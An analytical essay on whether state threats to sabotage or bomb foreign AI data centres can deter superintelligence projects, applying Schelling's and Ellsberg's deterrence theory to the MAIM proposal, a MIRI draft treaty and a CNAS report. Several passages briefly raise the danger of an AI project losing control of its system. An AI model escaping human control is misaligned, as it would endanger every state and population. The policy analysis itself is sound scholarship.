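# Can Threats to Attack AI Projects Be Believed? Red Lines, Deterrence and Credibility

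## What makes a threat of force believable?

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by threatening to make it fail or to respond with harm that outweighs the gain. The idea is old, but it became a field of theory during the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Since 2023 a few strategists and AI researchers have proposed applying it to artificial intelligence. States would announce limits on AI development and threaten any state that exceeded them with sabotage or, in the extreme case, air strikes on its data centres. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal in which rival powers deter each other this way.

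Suppose one government threatens to destroy another's data centre if it trains a particular AI system. The second government has put a lot of money into the system and expects a lot from it. It will stop only if it believes that the first government would notice the training in time, could end the project with missiles, and would fire them and accept any retaliation that followed. It also has to believe that its data centre will be safe if it stops.

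### What there is to destroy

Modern AI systems learn by adjusting billions of internal numbers until their output improves, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Specialised chips do the arithmetic, and data centres house, power and cool them. In a training run, thousands of chips work together, often for weeks or months, to produce one model. "Compute" is the amount of arithmetic, counted in single operations such as one multiplication. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 9 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so 10,000 such chips do about 9 × 10²⁵.

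Threats to attack AI projects are conceivable because the projects are so large. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that training at the frontier takes many thousands of advanced chips. Rivals can therefore probably see such projects and interfere with them, though Barnett and Scher add that this could change. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development.

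Strategists worry most about AI systems that nobody has announced yet. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper that proposed MAIM, defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They fear that superintelligence could come from an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous research in which a population of AI systems designs its own successors. In their illustration, one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace is copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped research up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

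According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might calm foreign fears about its AI programme, some writers expect that if only one country had very advanced AI, it would upset nuclear deterrence and gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in every domain indefinitely. Whether AI would do this is an open question. But if governments find it plausible, that is enough for one that fears falling behind to start considering threats, and for the one building the AI to start thinking the advantage is worth some danger.

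### The parts of a threat

Much of the vocabulary for discussing threats of force comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling and his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or destroys a thing regardless of what its owner wants. Coercion works by influencing the owner's choice, so it succeeds best when the force is never used. Bombing a data centre without warning is brute force, while threatening to bomb it if a certain training run begins is coercion.

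The condition in that announcement is the red line, a stated limit with a stated or implied response if someone crosses it. The term is common in nuclear diplomacy. The political scientists Altman and Miller describe how states set limits on another country's nuclear capabilities, and how that country risks punishment if it exceeds them.

In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, Schelling uses "deterrence" only for threats meant to keep an adversary from starting something, and coins "compellence" for threats meant to make an adversary act, for instance by retreating. After making a deterrent threat, a state can wait indefinitely for the other side to move. A compellent threat needs a deadline, or the target can put off complying forever. The threatening state must also make clear how much compliance is enough, because an order to go back, unlike an order to stay put, leaves open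 how far.

AI red lines can involve either deterrence or compellence. A warning against training runs above some size is deterrence if a government issues it before anyone has started one. But AI companies are already at work, and once a run has begun, the government must demand that someone switch off the chips and perhaps delete the model. That is compellence, which Schelling considered more complicated.

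A state can deter an AI project by denial, threatening to make it likely to fail, or by punishment, threatening harm that would outweigh the gains even if the project succeeded. A threat to wreck the data centre before training finishes is mostly denial, while a threat to bomb ports or cut off trade is punishment. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which tests the MAIM proposal against deterrence theory, notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less escalatory, provided that it is credible. MIRI doubts that it would be, because it expects sabotage and strikes to slow an AI project without ending it. It expects a threatening state that could only impose delays to drift towards punishment. Part of its evidence comes from tabletop exercises in which players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.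 This evidence is weak, as the essay more or less concedes, because a few rounds of role-play cannot show what missiles would do to a real data centre.

A threat is credible if the target believes the threatening state has both the capability and the resolve to carry it out. To show that capability is not enough without resolve, Schelling uses a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies bombs to anarchists and carries explosive in his pocket. The chemist explains that the London police leave him alone because they believe he would set it off.

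Schelling's rough rule, which he calls very tentative, is that everyone assumes a country will defend its homeland, while a threat to fight abroad takes work to make convincing. A threat to strike a foreign data centre seems to be the harder kind, since the threatening state would have to cross a border and attack first. Supporters of such threats reply that a rival's superintelligence would endanger the homeland itself. Hendrycks and colleagues argue this, and add that a project that lost control of its AI would endanger every other state too. The target therefore has to guess whether the threatening government believes this, and whether it would still believe it when the time came to strike.

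The remaining part is assurance, the promise that a target which complies will not be harmed. Schelling's example is "One more step and I shoot", which deters only if it carries the unspoken promise not to shoot a person who stands still. If the target expects an attack either way, the threat gives it no reason to hold back and some reason to hurry. With an ordinary deterrent threat, the target can mostly see that the promise is being kept, because each day it complies passes without an attack. Compellent threats, which demand that the target act, have no such record. A state that gives up one data centre under threat cannot easily know whether it will then be told to give up a second.

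### How much belief is enough

Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, models a threat as a simple game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the outcome or punish. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, so threats start out somewhat implausible. The threatener must make the threat plausible enough that the victim complies, and a short calculation shows how plausible it must be.

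Let G be what the target state gains if it crosses the line and nobody stops it. Let L be what it loses if somebody does: the building, the chips, the money and the time. Let p be the chance that the project gets stopped, as the target itself estimates it. Staying behind the line pays 0. Crossing pays, on average,

(1 − p)G − pL.

This falls below zero when p(G + L) is larger than G. Crossing therefore stops paying once p exceeds the critical probability

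p* = G / (G + L).

If G and L are both 10, p* is 10/20, or 50%. If G is 10 and L is 2, p* is 10/12, or about 83%. Because p* depends only on the ratio of G to L, it is about 91% whenever the prize is ten times the loss, and 25% whenever the loss is three times the prize.

For AI, the high figures seem more worrying than the low ones. A data centre is expensive, but a rich state can build another. If success would bring something like lasting dominance, G is much larger than L, and the target will cross the red line unless it is nearly certain that the threatening state would stop it. G is much smaller for a government that sees AI as a useful but ordinary technology, so a moderately believable threat might be enough to deter it.

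The target's estimate p is itself made of three others:

p = d × w × k.

Here d is the chance that the threatening state detects the crossing in time, w the chance that it then strikes, and k the chance that the strike stops the project. Because p is the product of the three, each has to be higher than the p the threatening state needs. If each is 80%, p is 51%, which is just high enough when G equals L but far short of 83%. For p to reach 83% with three equal factors, each has to be about 94%.

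A strong factor also cannot make up for a weak one. If the target thinks a strike would stop the project only half the time, p cannot rise above 50%, however good the satellites or determined the president. When L is 2, that threat fails even if everyone believes it will be carried out. Proving resolve, the subject of most writing on credibility, raises w but not d or k.

MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence that fit this arithmetic quite well. The line must permit monitoring (d), the threatening state's will (w) and capability (k) must be credible, and the threatened cost must outweigh the gains, which is the comparison with p*. The other three determine whether the calculation applies at all. There must be no way to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, the target must know where the line is, and the target must be a government that responds to costs and benefits. MIRI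 concludes that MAIM is weakest on the lines themselves, which it finds neither clear nor easy to monitor. Most disagreements about AI red lines are about how high d, w and k could go.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a late or failed strike costs the target nothing. Either the strike stops the project and the target loses L, or the target collects the whole of G. Real strikes that fail to end a project still kill people and wreck equipment. Suppose such a failed strike costs the target H. Crossing then stops paying when

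d × w × [k(G + L) + (1 − k)H] > G.

When G = 10, L = 2 and k = 50%, and detection and a strike are both certain, the threat that failed before works if H is larger than 8. So a state that cannot reliably stop a project can still deter it by threatening enough damage, although a threat of that size against a major power is close to a threat of war.

Damage that comes after the project has succeeded is a separate matter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to human-level AI, works out a similar break-even point for a nuclear first strike. In the nuclear case, the prospect of retaliation deters attack, because the worse the destruction, the larger the prize has to be before anyone attacks. The paper argues that the AI race lacks this deterrent because the winner would dominate the loser completely, leaving nobody able to retaliate. If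 so, it is about right to count the damage from late strikes as zero. But this is a strong assumption, because a loser with missile submarines would still have them when its rival finished a training run, and could retaliate until the winner had turned its AI into some means of disarming it.

The formula also sets the value of staying back at 0, which probably makes threats look more effective than they are. A target that complies may fear that the other side will attack anyway or quietly build the same system itself. If C is the expected loss from staying back, the critical probability becomes (G + C)/(G + L), which expresses Schelling's point about assurance in numbers. With G and L at 10 and C at 2, it rises from 50% to 60%. Once C is as large as L, no threat works, because the target has nothing to gain by obeying.

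### Who is on the other end

The same threat can be more believable to one target than to another. Schelling observes that the willingness to hurt, and so the credibility of a threat, depends on how much the adversary can hurt in return. A nuclear-armed rival can hit back, so it has reason to put w low. It is also the kind of state most likely to turn a lead in AI into dominance, so its G is high. A threat that would hurt its maker can still work if the target believes it. Schelling gives the example of pedestrians who make trucks stop by stepping out in front of them.

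A weaker state without nuclear weapons can do less to retaliate, so w is higher. It probably has fewer data centres and would find them harder to replace, which raises both k and L. In theory, this makes it the easiest target to deter, unless a powerful ally backs it. The difficulty is likely to be assurance, because a small state that already expects a stronger enemy to attack it has a large C and may see the forbidden system as its only protection.

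Private companies usually run AI projects, which complicates threats further. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some of the world's most powerful corporations are financing the projects that aim at superintelligence. The threat goes to the government of the country where the data centre stands, but the company decides what to train. Schelling remarks that a threat of damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle, and that whoever makes such a threat hopes the other driver is in control of the car. A threat against a company's project therefore works only if the government believes it and is able and willing to make the company stop. MIRI suggests that a government might let its firms continue for fear that intervening would spoil its own chance of winning.

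The company also weighs the threat for itself, and may count on its government's air defences or assume that nobody would start a war over a commercial building. But a firm that has borrowed heavily to build one giant data centre might fear losing it more than its government would, and could give in to a threat that the government was prepared to ignore. Some companies train their models abroad, which makes it unclear which government the threat should address.

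## Who has proposed attacking AI projects, and on what trigger?

Four proposals, all written by people outside government, have brought attacks on data centres into public debate. The earliest is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article in *TIME* magazine by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. It calls for a worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced by air strikes if necessary. MAIM followed in March 2025. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would let member states attack projects that breach its limits. The most recent is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, for the Center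 for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks.

| Proposal | Who threatens whom | Trigger | Most severe response | How openly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky's moratorium | Members threaten countries outside it | Building a large cluster of AI chips | Air strike, at some risk of nuclear war | Explicitly, in diplomacy |
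| MAIM | Rival powers threaten each other | A bid for sole dominance in AI | Strikes on data centres, then wider hostilities | Mostly unspoken so far |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Members threaten any state, member or not | Evidence of work towards superintelligence | Military destruction of AI hardware | In the treaty text |
| Stokes's report | The United States might act against China | China close to AGI, or first to reach it | Strikes on data centres | As planning, with no threat issued |

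### What would set off an attack

Yudkowsky proposes that members of the agreement be willing to bomb a cluster of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, if intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement is building one. A construction site is probably easier to spot than a training run, and a strike at that stage would come before any dangerous model existed. But he doesn't say how large a cluster would have to be to justify a strike. He also wants the limit on training compute to fall over the years as training methods become more efficient, so a target state would need to know the current limit as well as the rule.

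The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the figures that Yudkowsky left out. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 100 days is about 90 times that limit. For models that existed before the treaty took effect, the draft would ban further training above 10²³ operations. A state would have to report smaller runs above 10²² operations beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

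Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would also have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters estimate that they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore do modest training but would find it impractical to break the main ban.

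The drafters would rather have limited what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low compute limit to leave a margin for better algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would therefore begin as compellence, giving states 120 days to register their large chip clusters.

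The low limit makes the threat less credible. A government might doubt that anyone would start a war over a training run no larger than one a company had already completed without disaster. The drafters could plausibly reply that the forbidden run would use better algorithms and produce a more dangerous model, but the target would still have to believe that the threatening state saw it that way.

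The trigger for force is credible evidence that a state or other actor is doing prohibited work aimed at superintelligence, or imminently intends to, not the crossing of a numerical limit in itself. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Proving that a foreign laboratory is trying to build it would be very hard, so the treaty presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is doing so. This presumption covers only the training limits, so a state accused of hiding chips or doing banned research could still dispute what the work was for.

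MAIM has no such figures. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to follow any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", and a government could dispute nearly every word of that phrase. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes the argument to be that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, and will use force to prevent it. On this reading, the trigger is the point at which a state becomes frightened enough to use force. The target has to guess where that point is, and may guess too early or too late.

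Stokes's trigger is imprecise. He divides the US–China rivalry into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases might blur if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight. American analysts could then disagree about whether China was on the cusp. He also finds that AGI is not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, at least not yet. An American government acting on his scenario might look for a Chinese rush to AGI that was not happening. He recommends, among other things, developing a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. Any usable trigger would probably need something like it.

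### What the attackers would do

The MAIM paper describes a ladder of escalation that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. The covert steps fit poorly with a theory of deterrence. Covert sabotage might slow a project, but if the engineers took it for an ordinary fault, their government would learn nothing about the saboteur's resolve.

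The treaty's equivalent is a set of "Protective Actions". Except in emergencies, Scher and colleagues would have members first try trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize chips, or disable or destroy AI hardware by military action. It would not need prior permission from the treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China.

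Several provisions seem designed to provide assurance. An attacking state would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it would have to stop once the coalition certified that the forbidden work had ended. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but it acts only by consensus, so either superpower could apparently block a finding against itself. A small state would therefore have good reason to believe the threat and less reason to trust the protection against abuse.

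The draft also commits members not to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets its conditions. If everyone kept that promise, carrying out the threat would be less risky for the attacker, and the target should rate a strike as more likely. But a nuclear-armed member seems very unlikely to keep it just after missiles have destroyed one of its data centres.

Other provisions would make a strike easier, because chips in declared facilities are easier to watch and disable. The drafters say that the expectation of such action strengthens deterrence by denial. A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters. It could still be attacked afterwards if evidence showed it was working towards superintelligence. The drafters concede that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation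 Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

Yudkowsky has no comparable set of intermediate steps. He wants governments to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium.

According to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wants Washington to examine whether diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and military force could keep China from achieving AGI first. He discusses bombing the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including preventive strikes before the system exists. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his suggestion that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The French technology site Developpez, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime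 qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes him as calling bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, according to The Star. This is some evidence that missiles can reach data centres, but weak evidence that a state would start a war to hit one, because Iran was already fighting.

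### Declared threats and unspoken ones

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky says governments should state explicitly in diplomacy that they rank preventing AI extinction scenarios above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wants allied nuclear powers to say that they will run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. A leader who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone might mean this, but any other leader would be bluffing, so foreign governments would look for other signs of what the leader believed.

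Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, considered leaving the threat of force unstated, as they say similar agreements often do. They give two reasons for spelling it out. The treaty depends on deterrence, which they think works better when everyone understands the consequences, and a written rule can also limit when states may use force. They want the threat to restrain even governments that wrongly see superintelligence as a benefit, which have a large G and so are the hardest to deter. Whether precise threats deter better is disputed, and some strategists defend vague ones.

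Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. On this view nobody has to announce a threat, because each power can see that its rivals could sabotage its projects and would have reason to. The claim partly answers the charge that they advocate attacks, since they can say that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance whether or not anyone recommended it. But they also want the powers to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a small act of sabotage for the start of a war, and that is advice about how to threaten. Nor does a rival's ability to attack show that it would. If the companies that CNAS describes as guided by the goal of AGI already expected foreign sabotage, they would presumably be preparing for it, and evidence that they were would strengthen the MAIM claim.

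One of the nine recommendations in Stokes's report is that the United States conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise could end in a decision never to strike. He went a little further at an online event on 3 September 2026. According to The Star, he said the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify intervening. He did not call for a strike or propose that Washington announce a red line.

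Without an announcement, a strike on China would be brute force, not coercion. The published discussion might still raise China's estimate of American resolve, but talk of preventive strikes with no stated limit also raises C, the loss China expects even if it holds back.

Chinese media reacted quickly. On 4 September the Shanghai news site Guancha published an article whose title, in translation, is *"Reckless in the Extreme": US Think Tank Proposes Attacking Chinese Data Centres* (2026). Guancha complained that the report used a hypothetical technology as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure, and so pushed technological competition towards a hot war. The military channel of the portal China.com (2026) ran nearly the same headline. The headline's wording resembles a comment in The Star by William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who called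 it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres over how China might use them in future. Neither article is a Chinese government statement.

### What governments have said

Official talks on AI have dealt with shared risks. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments endorsed this limit on AI but attached no threat to it.

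Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to CNAS, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which Stokes thinks has improved the prospects for AI diplomacy. The Star reported in early September that the two leaders were due to discuss AI governance in Washington later that month. Stokes told the online event that the best case was for both sides to find the talks constructive.

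Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI safety should be an important topic in high-level US–China meetings, because instability that begins in one country can quickly spread to others. This is closer to the MIRI draft's concern with shared danger than to the rivalry in MAIM, though CISS calls for dialogue rather than enforcement.

A summit discussion or a channel for talks is not a red line. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, let alone enforce one on others. If either government wanted to set a red line, the new channel would be a natural place to deliver the warning privately. The other government could take a private warning seriously, although a leader can more easily back down from a threat made only in private.

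## Would a state carry out the threat once the line was crossed?

Suppose Washington or Beijing drew a red line and the other crossed it. The threat would have failed in its main purpose, preventing the crossing, and the government that made it would have to decide whether to attack. The builders of the AI system can anticipate this decision, so they will believe the threat only if they think an attack would still serve the attacker's interests at that point.

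Nuclear deterrence has a similar problem. Once an enemy has destroyed a country's cities, firing back saves nobody, so it is hard to say why a leader would do it. An attack on an AI project is easier to explain because it would come before the harm and might prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), both of the Center for AI Safety, make this point in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* against critics who hold MAIM to the standards of nuclear retaliation. The attacker would still have to think the attack was worthwhile.

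### When a strike is worth its cost

Let π (a probability here, not the number 3.14) be the chance that the project, if left alone, leads to the harm that the threatening state fears. Let H be the size of that harm and W the cost of the conflict that a strike would bring on. As before, k is the chance that the strike stops the project. Striking pays when

k × π × H > W.

Suppose H is 100, k is 50% and W is 20. If the government puts π at 10%, a strike averts an expected harm of 5, which is less than W, so the threat is a bluff. If it puts π at 50%, the strike averts 25 and the threat is real. The break-even value of π is W/(kH), which is 40% here.

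Nobody can measure π or H, because superintelligence does not exist yet. Two governments assessing the same data centre could arrive at 5 and 25. The target's estimate of w, the chance of a strike, is therefore mostly a guess about what the threatening government believes lies beyond the line. A government can commit itself in advance, so that backing down would do it some harm.

The chance that a strike works, k, enters p directly and also affects whether the state strikes at all. If k falls from 50% to 30% while π stays at 50%, the strike averts an expected loss of only 15, and a government that would lose 20 by striking should not strike. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay that models attacks on computing power, says that "will to strike is downstream of capability to strike."

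An attack with a small chance of success can still be worthwhile if the attacker loses little by making it. Suppose a state loses only 1 by launching a covert cyberattack that has a 5% chance of stopping the project. With π at 50%, the attack averts an expected loss of 2.5, so it is worth trying. A threat of covert sabotage is therefore much easier to believe than a threat of missiles. It is also much less frightening, since a 5% chance of being stopped is far below any critical probability that would make a builder hold back.

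### What lies beyond the line

The disagreement about H is largely about nuclear weapons. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. To escape that fear, a country with AGI would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence.

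A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. It would depend on thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent planner could estimate the strike's chance of success. The rival could also add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or choose its moves by tossing a coin in private. Fearon thinks defence would probably be even harder, because an attacker facing a good missile shield could turn to undersea drones or smuggled bombs.

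Fearon uses the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not made it give up its weapons programme. If a state this weak can hold out, China could presumably hold out against an America with AGI. Fearon expects AGI to help in conventional fights over marginal territory, so H is not zero. But he concludes that there is less reason to take extreme measures for fear of another country getting AGI first. Stokes also argues, in a CNAS report, that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might sometimes be unworkable.

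Hendrycks and Khoja think sole possession of superintelligence would threaten a rival's survival. They emphasize speed more than any particular superweapon, since a state with superhuman AI scientists could field new weapons faster than others could answer them. That might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They add that American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. Fearon's argument concerns what AGI would let its owner do to a rival, so it also leaves out the danger of a project losing control of its AI. Missiles that deter a government might not deter an AI that no government controls.

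Fearon seems to have the better case on the early years of AGI, since submarines and factories do not change quickly. But Hendrycks and Khoja do not need to show that dominance would follow, because in the example above a government that put the chance of dominance at just over 40% would have reason to strike.

Nuclear weapons also affect W. If Fearon is right, the target's missiles remain dangerous, so a strike would be very dangerous for the attacker and would prevent rather little. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, H is enormous, but the target's missiles still work on the day of the strike. A threat against a nuclear power is therefore most believable from a government that expects its own nuclear weapons to become useless soon and is willing to face the other side's weapons now.

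It is unclear how many governments expect this. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, argues in another chapter of the collection that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how fast it is approaching. He notes that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, expecting China to put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built. A government that thinks this way has a low π, so its threats to bomb American data centres would be bluffs.

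Mueller's RAND colleague Michael Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most accounts, Chinese officials do not sense an approaching strategic defeat. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps. If he is right, there may never be a single step that looks dangerous enough to justify a war, even if all the steps together would have justified one. Mazarr allows that Chinese officials could become alarmed if a single, profound threshold did appear.

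### What a strike would achieve

Even a frightened government has to ask whether a strike would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the MAIM proposal within days of its publication, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In Mazarr's later restatement, they objected that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. If they are right, a conventional attack has a low k and a nuclear one has a W that hardly any H could exceed.

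*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* puts the number of targets at several dozen, counting only computing clusters and the chip supply chain. But its model suggests that even destroying 90% of a country's AI computing power would barely delay superintelligence, because each year's construction adds more than the year before. Attacks on chip production cause longer delays if they come early, but that is when a government has the least evidence that anything dangerous is under way. Overall, the essay estimates a delay of roughly one to five years, and no more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

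The defending government could recover much of the lost time by seizing the surviving chips and giving them to its leading laboratory. After a limited attack, that laboratory might even have more computing power than it would have had without the attack. The model assumes that the defender pays to rebuild at full speed, but the essay admits that private investors would probably be scared off, so real delays could be longer. The essay also finds that k depends on who is attacking. China would have to hit far more targets than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to reach across an ocean, so an American threat should be easier to believe than a Chinese one.

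David Abecassis of MIRI makes a similar case about cyberattacks. He expects sabotage to slow projects without ending them. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to an earlier version of the model if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

A strike that only delays the project averts only part of the harm. Suppose the strike is certain to cause a delay, and the delay averts a quarter of H. With π at 50%, the strike is worth 0.25 × 0.5 × 100 = 12.5, less than its cost of 20. Striking would make sense only if the government put π above 80%.

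Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the prospect of a strike would change the builder's mind. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that halting AI development is essentially as bad for a state as being attacked, because it loses the programme either way. In the formula p* = G/(G + L), L is only what the builder would lose from a strike beyond what it would lose by complying. If a strike takes nothing more, L is zero and p* is 100%, so the builder might as well try.

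This seems about right for quiet sabotage of a training run. It is less convincing for missiles, which would also destroy chips that a company could have used for ordinary AI services, and would probably kill people. A state that heeds the warning before it builds anything also saves the construction money. Abecassis adds that leaders often dislike risk, so a near-certain loss of a huge investment could deter a cautious government even when the average payoff favours going ahead.

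Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a rival that keeps racing. Step-by-step sabotage would show the rival how alarmed other states were and how far they might go. If states tied their threats to especially dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the rival might choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it ignored every warning and fortified its data centres, other states would have good evidence of its intentions and could justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can build a more stable arrangement, so a delay would achieve much of what they want.

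The reply concedes that the rival might not stop, and argues that a strike's value depends on whether the threatening state uses the time to catch up or negotiate an agreement. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* is pessimistic about both, because a country that had just been bombed would probably move its AI work into hardened sites under military control and concentrate on beating its attacker. Delays from covert sabotage might be easier to use well, since they leave more room for talks.

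### How the target can answer

Besides complying or waiting to be hit, a target state can try to avert an attack on its AI development. Mueller groups the ways to do so into protecting itself, threatening to respond, and reassuring the would-be attacker. Each affects a different part of the strike condition.

Protection lowers k. It includes air defences, hardened or hidden facilities, and spreading the work over many sites so that no single loss is fatal. But most of the cost comes up front, and an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. Protection can also backfire. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fortification in defiance of warnings as a sign of hostile intent, so it would raise π. If hardening cut k from 50% to 30% but raised π from 50% to 90%, a strike would avert 27, up from 25. A government that saw the fortification under way might also decide to strike before it was finished.

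A target can raise W by threatening to retaliate. With H at 100 and k at 50%, a strike can avert at most 50, so a target that pushed W above 50 would be safe however frightened its rival was. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, see this as the biggest weakness of MAIM. They point out that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that a missile strike on a data centre would be worse. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney sketch a strategy in which Washington promises massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects, and makes it difficult for China to tell how advanced they are. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed rules.

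But the counter-threat has to be credible too, and few people would expect Washington to start a nuclear war over a damaged cooling system. Mueller thinks attacks below some level must carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, though nobody knows in advance what that level is. An attacker that expects to stay anonymous is also hard to deter. Threatening the attacker's own AI industry does not help much either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly give up its weaker programme to destroy the leader's. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen.

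Reassurance lowers the rival's estimates of π and H. A state can offer it by sharing technology, being open about its AI projects, or deliberately leaving its own data centres open to attack. Mueller warns that a state cannot get the full benefits of both protection and vulnerability. He also warns that reputations change slowly, so a few gestures of restraint may not outweigh years of suspicion.

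In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it. Their strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient, which lowers k for an attacker, and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, which lowers the H that Washington faces. A country that could survive a rival's AGI would have less need to threaten the rival's data centres, and any such threat would be harder to believe. Mazarr goes further and proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress.

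A model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), by another RAND author, suggests that rivals might find restraint difficult. It starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In an invented example, two states each get 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Both states therefore choose sabotage and end up with 1. Root finds that powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes make the dilemma worse, though shared dangers such as misuse or misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation.

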